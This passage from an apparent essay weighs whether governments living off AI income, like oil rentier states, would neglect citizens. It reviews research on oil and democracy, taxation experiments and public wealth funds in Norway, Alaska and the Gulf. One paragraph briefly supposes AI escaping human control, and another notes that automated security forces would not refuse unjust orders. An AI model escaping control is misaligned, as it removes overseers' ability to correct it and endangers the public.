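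The model also leaves out shares that citizens own themselves. Suppose citizens owned AI shares, and the state could get the same 5 only by taxing the income from those shares. Then a would be 10, D would be 0, and h would return to 1. This assumes that the state would need people's cooperation to collect the tax. If a few companies deducted it before paying dividends, the state might need very little cooperation.

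### Objections and replies

AI income may not be rent in Beblawi's sense. He required rent to come from abroad because rent from within a country can last only if the country's economy is productive. Oil is already in the ground, but AI companies have to keep improving their products, and they need engineers, electricity, courts and customers. A government that let these decline would lose its income. This objection is weaker for a country that owns shares in foreign AI companies, since its income would come from abroad. Even at home, a productive economy might not need many people. Drago and Laine expect companies to trade more with each other and with governments. A government would then have a reason to maintain power plants and courts, but not necessarily schools for everyone.

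Voters can also have power without paying much tax. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians compete for their votes. This example is only partly reassuring, because retired people vote alongside workers whom the government still needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to advise them and write laws, and automated security forces would not refuse an unjust order as soldiers or police officers sometimes do. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse but are not confident that it is enough.

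People may also stay economically useful. Many parents would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that this preference would not give a government a financial reason to fund schools. But if parents still earned money, they could pay teachers themselves, and the government could tax both. Drago and Laine expect robots to develop more slowly than software, which would preserve some manual jobs for a time. They also cite economic modeling in which wages collapse as AI takes over every task. In another scenario, wages fall sharply but later recover because some tasks remain for people. In the first version of the model, even partial usefulness would help, because h depends on the size of AI income relative to a.

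The last objection is that full automation could bring greater dangers before any government had time to neglect its people. AI capable of running an entire economy could also help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control. Drago and Laine take these dangers seriously, but they expect progress to be gradual enough for economic incentives to matter too. They also fear that a government would respond to an AI disaster by taking control of the most advanced systems. The state could then end up owning AI for security reasons, even if it had never decided to live off the income.

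## What oil states, wealth funds and experiments show

Oil states have relied on oil income for decades, so they are the main evidence on whether income from assets weakens democracy. That evidence is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns when governments began to own the oil.

### Oil and democracy

Ross's 2001 article used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted a government's democracy rating five years later, on a scale from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier rating. Fuel exports of about 45 percent of GDP, the level of Nigeria or Kuwait, were associated with a rating about 1.5 points lower. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods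 did not. This fits rentier-state theory, because farming produces little rent and employs many people.

Ross estimated that oil did the most damage in poor countries. In his example, a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points if its average income had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

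The weakness of this method is that oil countries differ from other countries in many ways, and Ross could control for only some of them. A common remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, greater reliance went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no resource curse in their statistical tests, some of which covered 163 countries.

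Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared oil countries with their own past. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Andersen and Ross also objected that countries produced almost no oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

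Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.7 percent for countries without oil and 1.6 percent for oil producers. Over 22 years at those rates, a country without oil would have a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic, compared with 29 percent for an oil producer.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to nationalization. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil outside the West and kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, mostly between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

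If Andersen and Ross are right, having a valuable industry did little political harm until the state captured its income. The same might then be true of AI. But the 1970s are poor evidence that state ownership does more harm than taxation, because a government that taxed the foreign companies at 98 percent would have received about as much money. Andersen and Ross do mention that ownership added secrecy, since rulers could hand out favors through national oil companies and hide the transactions. A fund that published its accounts would make this harder.

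Nationalization is also only one possible explanation. Oil prices rose steeply in the same years, so governments would have become richer even with their old share of the profits. Andersen and Ross write that they cannot prove their explanation without better data on when each country nationalized its oil. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the year they assume it began. In one model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the start year is 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is 1984.

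The finding mainly concerns countries that were already authoritarian. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil had no average effect on democracies. This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, but few democracies have depended mainly on oil. One of them, Venezuela, became authoritarian under Hugo Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro.

Private ownership may not remove the danger either. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik, 2017) argues that scholars have overstated the role of oil in the Middle East, because Egypt, Jordan and Syria have many of the same problems with much less oil. It also blames foreign aid, money sent home by workers abroad, and the protected markets that governments create for businesses close to them. A government could do the same with AI by giving its allies a private monopoly and relying on their support.

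### Whether taxpayers demand more

Country comparisons cannot easily show why oil would matter. If it matters because untaxed citizens ask less of their government, taxing people should make them ask more, and researchers can test that directly.

The best test took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighborhoods among the city's 356. The collectors registered each property, wrote a tax number on a wall of the house and asked the owner to pay. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) reports that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent.

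Weigel then measured whether people came to town hall meetings with officials or handed in an anonymous evaluation of the government. The campaign raised participation from roughly 16 to 21 percent, even though taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The effect was still present an average of eight months after the collectors' visits.

In the taxed neighborhoods, 86 percent of the participants had not paid the tax. Weigel thinks they were mostly bargaining. Once the government had asked for money, people could refuse to pay until it offered them something. One resident complained about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" But people who had already paid, and so had nothing left to withhold, took part about as often as those who had not. Some people may instead have concluded that a government able to collect taxes was worth talking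 to. Weigel did not study whether the government did what people asked.

In Kananga, a visit from a tax collector seems to have prompted people to participate in politics, but a tax on AI companies' profits would involve no such visit. A token tax would be included in the price of a service, and many customers might never notice it. Weigel suggests that governments may even prefer inconspicuous taxes because they provoke less participation. Taxing AI companies might therefore lead to no more political participation than owning them.

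Other experiments changed what people knew about public money or imitated taxation in a game. During a public awareness campaign in Indonesia, Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, varied what 1,863 people heard about the source of the government's revenue. The Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* summarizes her finding as greater willingness to monitor and punish the government when people pay taxes. This slightly overstates the result, because the experiment drew attention to taxes but did not collect any. The difference also disappeared when people received information about how the government spent the money. If that result holds elsewhere, publishing a fund's accounts could partly replace taxation as a way to make people more willing to hold the government to account.

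In laboratory games in Uganda, Lucy Martin found that taxing players made them 12 percent more willing to punish a leader who misused the money. The increase was 30 percent in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. She attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than missing a gain of the same size. On her account, a player who earns money and then loses part of it to a tax is angrier about waste than one who never had the money.

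Larger experiments in Ghana and Uganda found no such difference. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues asked representative samples of citizens to take action to monitor public money from taxes, oil or foreign aid (*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, 2019). In an earlier version of the study, *Taxation without Representation?*, about half of the participants signed petitions and donated money, wherever the public money came from. The researchers suggest this is because value-added taxes hide what people pay, and because people feel they own all public money anyway.

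That second suggestion led to a different theory. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that people demand more when they regard public money as their own, and that taxation is only one way to create this feeling. In its experiments in Uganda and Ghana, people with a stronger sense of ownership made more demands on the government. This helps the case for a public AI fund, because a government could encourage that sense of ownership by telling citizens that the fund belongs to them and paying them a share of it.

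Alvarado and colleagues (2024), who ran their own experiment in rural villages in Peru, similarly think the earlier research suggests that taxpayers may be demanding because they feel a sense of ownership, which people can have without paying a tax. No experiment on a new sample seems to have settled the question in 2025 or 2026. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a rerun of Paler's own data and code reproduced seven of eight claims from her study. The rerun checked her calculations but cannot show whether the result would hold in another country.

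### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

People have had decades to get used to some public funds, which no experiment can offer. The figures below are for 2024 and 2025.

| Fund | Size | Role in the budget | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | About $1.7 trillion at the end of 2024 | Pays for about a quarter of government spending | High taxes on income and consumption |
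| Alaska Permanent Fund | A little over $80 billion in mid-2025 | Supplies more than half of the state's unrestricted general revenue, which excludes federal aid | No state tax on personal income or sales |
| Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | About $910 billion at the end of 2024 | No fixed share, and oil still supplies most revenue | Value-added tax, but no tax on citizens' wages |

Norway gets oil income from both taxes and ownership. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, holds direct stakes in oil and gas fields, and owns two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. The government puts its net oil income into its wealth fund, which invests only abroad. Under a 2001 rule, the government may spend the fund's expected return after inflation, now set at 3 percent a year, although it can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. Parliament votes to move the money into the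 budget.

Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and cannot hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company it invests in. It already has large holdings in AI companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Norway therefore profits from AI without controlling it, and a fall in AI shares would hurt its fund less than Sanders's AI-only fund.

Norwegians have kept their democracy and their welfare state. But Norway was a democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil in 1969, and it still depends on taxpayers for most of its budget. Its success is evidence that a tax state can safely own a great deal, but it is little evidence about what happens when a state stops needing taxes.

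Alaska is closer to that position. It repealed its personal income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful, and in 1982 it began paying every eligible resident a yearly dividend from the fund. The dividend gave people a strong sense of ownership. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings for government.

Despite that feeling, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, after oil prices had fallen. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature had to approve the money annually, regardless of the dividend formula. Since 2018 the state has been able to draw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, and the dividend competes with schools and other services for this money. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the old formula would have paid.

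Public services have also lost funding. In 2019 Governor Mike Dunleavy, who had promised a larger dividend, tried to cut state support for the University of Alaska by about 41 percent in a single year. After protests and a campaign to remove him from office, he agreed to a much smaller cut spread over three years. Alaska's voters could still restrain a government that did not tax their wages, but many also wanted the larger checks.

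Without an income tax, Alaska also gains less from economic growth. If a new company brings a thousand workers to Anchorage, the state has to educate their children and maintain their roads but collects no tax on their wages. Some Alaskans call this the "Alaska disconnect." It is a mild but real case of the weaker incentive that Drago and Laine fear. The disconnect comes from the lack of an income tax, which Alaska could restore while keeping the fund.

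The Gulf states have large funds but few of Norway's controls. Malik writes that many of these funds are unusually opaque and lack clear rules on withdrawals, and that governments do not consistently follow the rules that exist. Daoud points out that Saudi Arabia's ruler, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2016 that he wanted investments to become the source of the government's revenue. So far, the Gulf has instead become more dependent on oil. Daoud calculates that the oil price the Gulf economies need to cover their imports and the money foreign workers send home rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024.

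Some of this oil money now goes into AI. Abu Dhabi set up the investment company MGX in 2024, with its state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. MGX has invested in OpenAI and was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund created Humain in 2025 to build data centers and develop AI models. MGX is mainly an example of owning shares in foreign companies, while Humain is closer to public compute.

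Neither Humain nor MGX appears to publish what it contributes to a government budget, and both are still mainly spending money. They matter politically more for who controls them than for the revenue they provide. Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs MGX. In Norway, by contrast, an elected parliament decides how to spend the wealth fund's money.

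The design of the funds does not explain all these differences. Before they had oil, the Gulf states were already monarchies and Norway was already a democracy. *L'artefact de la malédiction des ressources naturelles* (Matata Ponyo Mapon and Tsasa, 2019), a study of mineral exporters, also attributes success mainly to leadership and governance, although its first author is a former prime minister of Congo and may be inclined to think leadership important. The study found that the resource-rich countries with poor economies all had a narrow range of exports, which is another reason for a fund to own more than AI companies.

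### From oil to AI

Even the richest oil states have needed workers, which has given some of them power over the government. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the shah's income a few months before he fell. Venezuela's government survived a similar strike in 2002 and 2003, but it fired about 18,000 oil workers and lost much of the industry's expertise. If AI systems could run the data centers and replace the engineers, a strike would do a government much less harm.

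Workers in oil states can also emigrate, which deprives the government of doctors and teachers as well as taxpayers. A government that could replace them with AI might not try to keep them. Wages also give people leverage through taxes. Alaska gave up its income tax voluntarily and could bring it back because Alaskans still earn wages. The people of Kananga could bargain because they had a little money to withhold. People without wages would not have this leverage, and no oil state or experiment has put a whole population in that position.

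The small Gulf monarchies may be the closest parallel. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most private-sector work. The governments could run much of their economies without their own citizens' labor, yet they still provide for them in the ways Beblawi described. The foreign workers, whom the economy needs, have far fewer rights. This is evidence against the idea that governments look after people only when their work is valuable.

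Qatar is also evidence that a government can look after people without giving them much say in government. Generosity is easier in a small country. Qatar divides its gas income among fewer than half a million citizens, while an American AI fund would have to support hundreds of times as many people.
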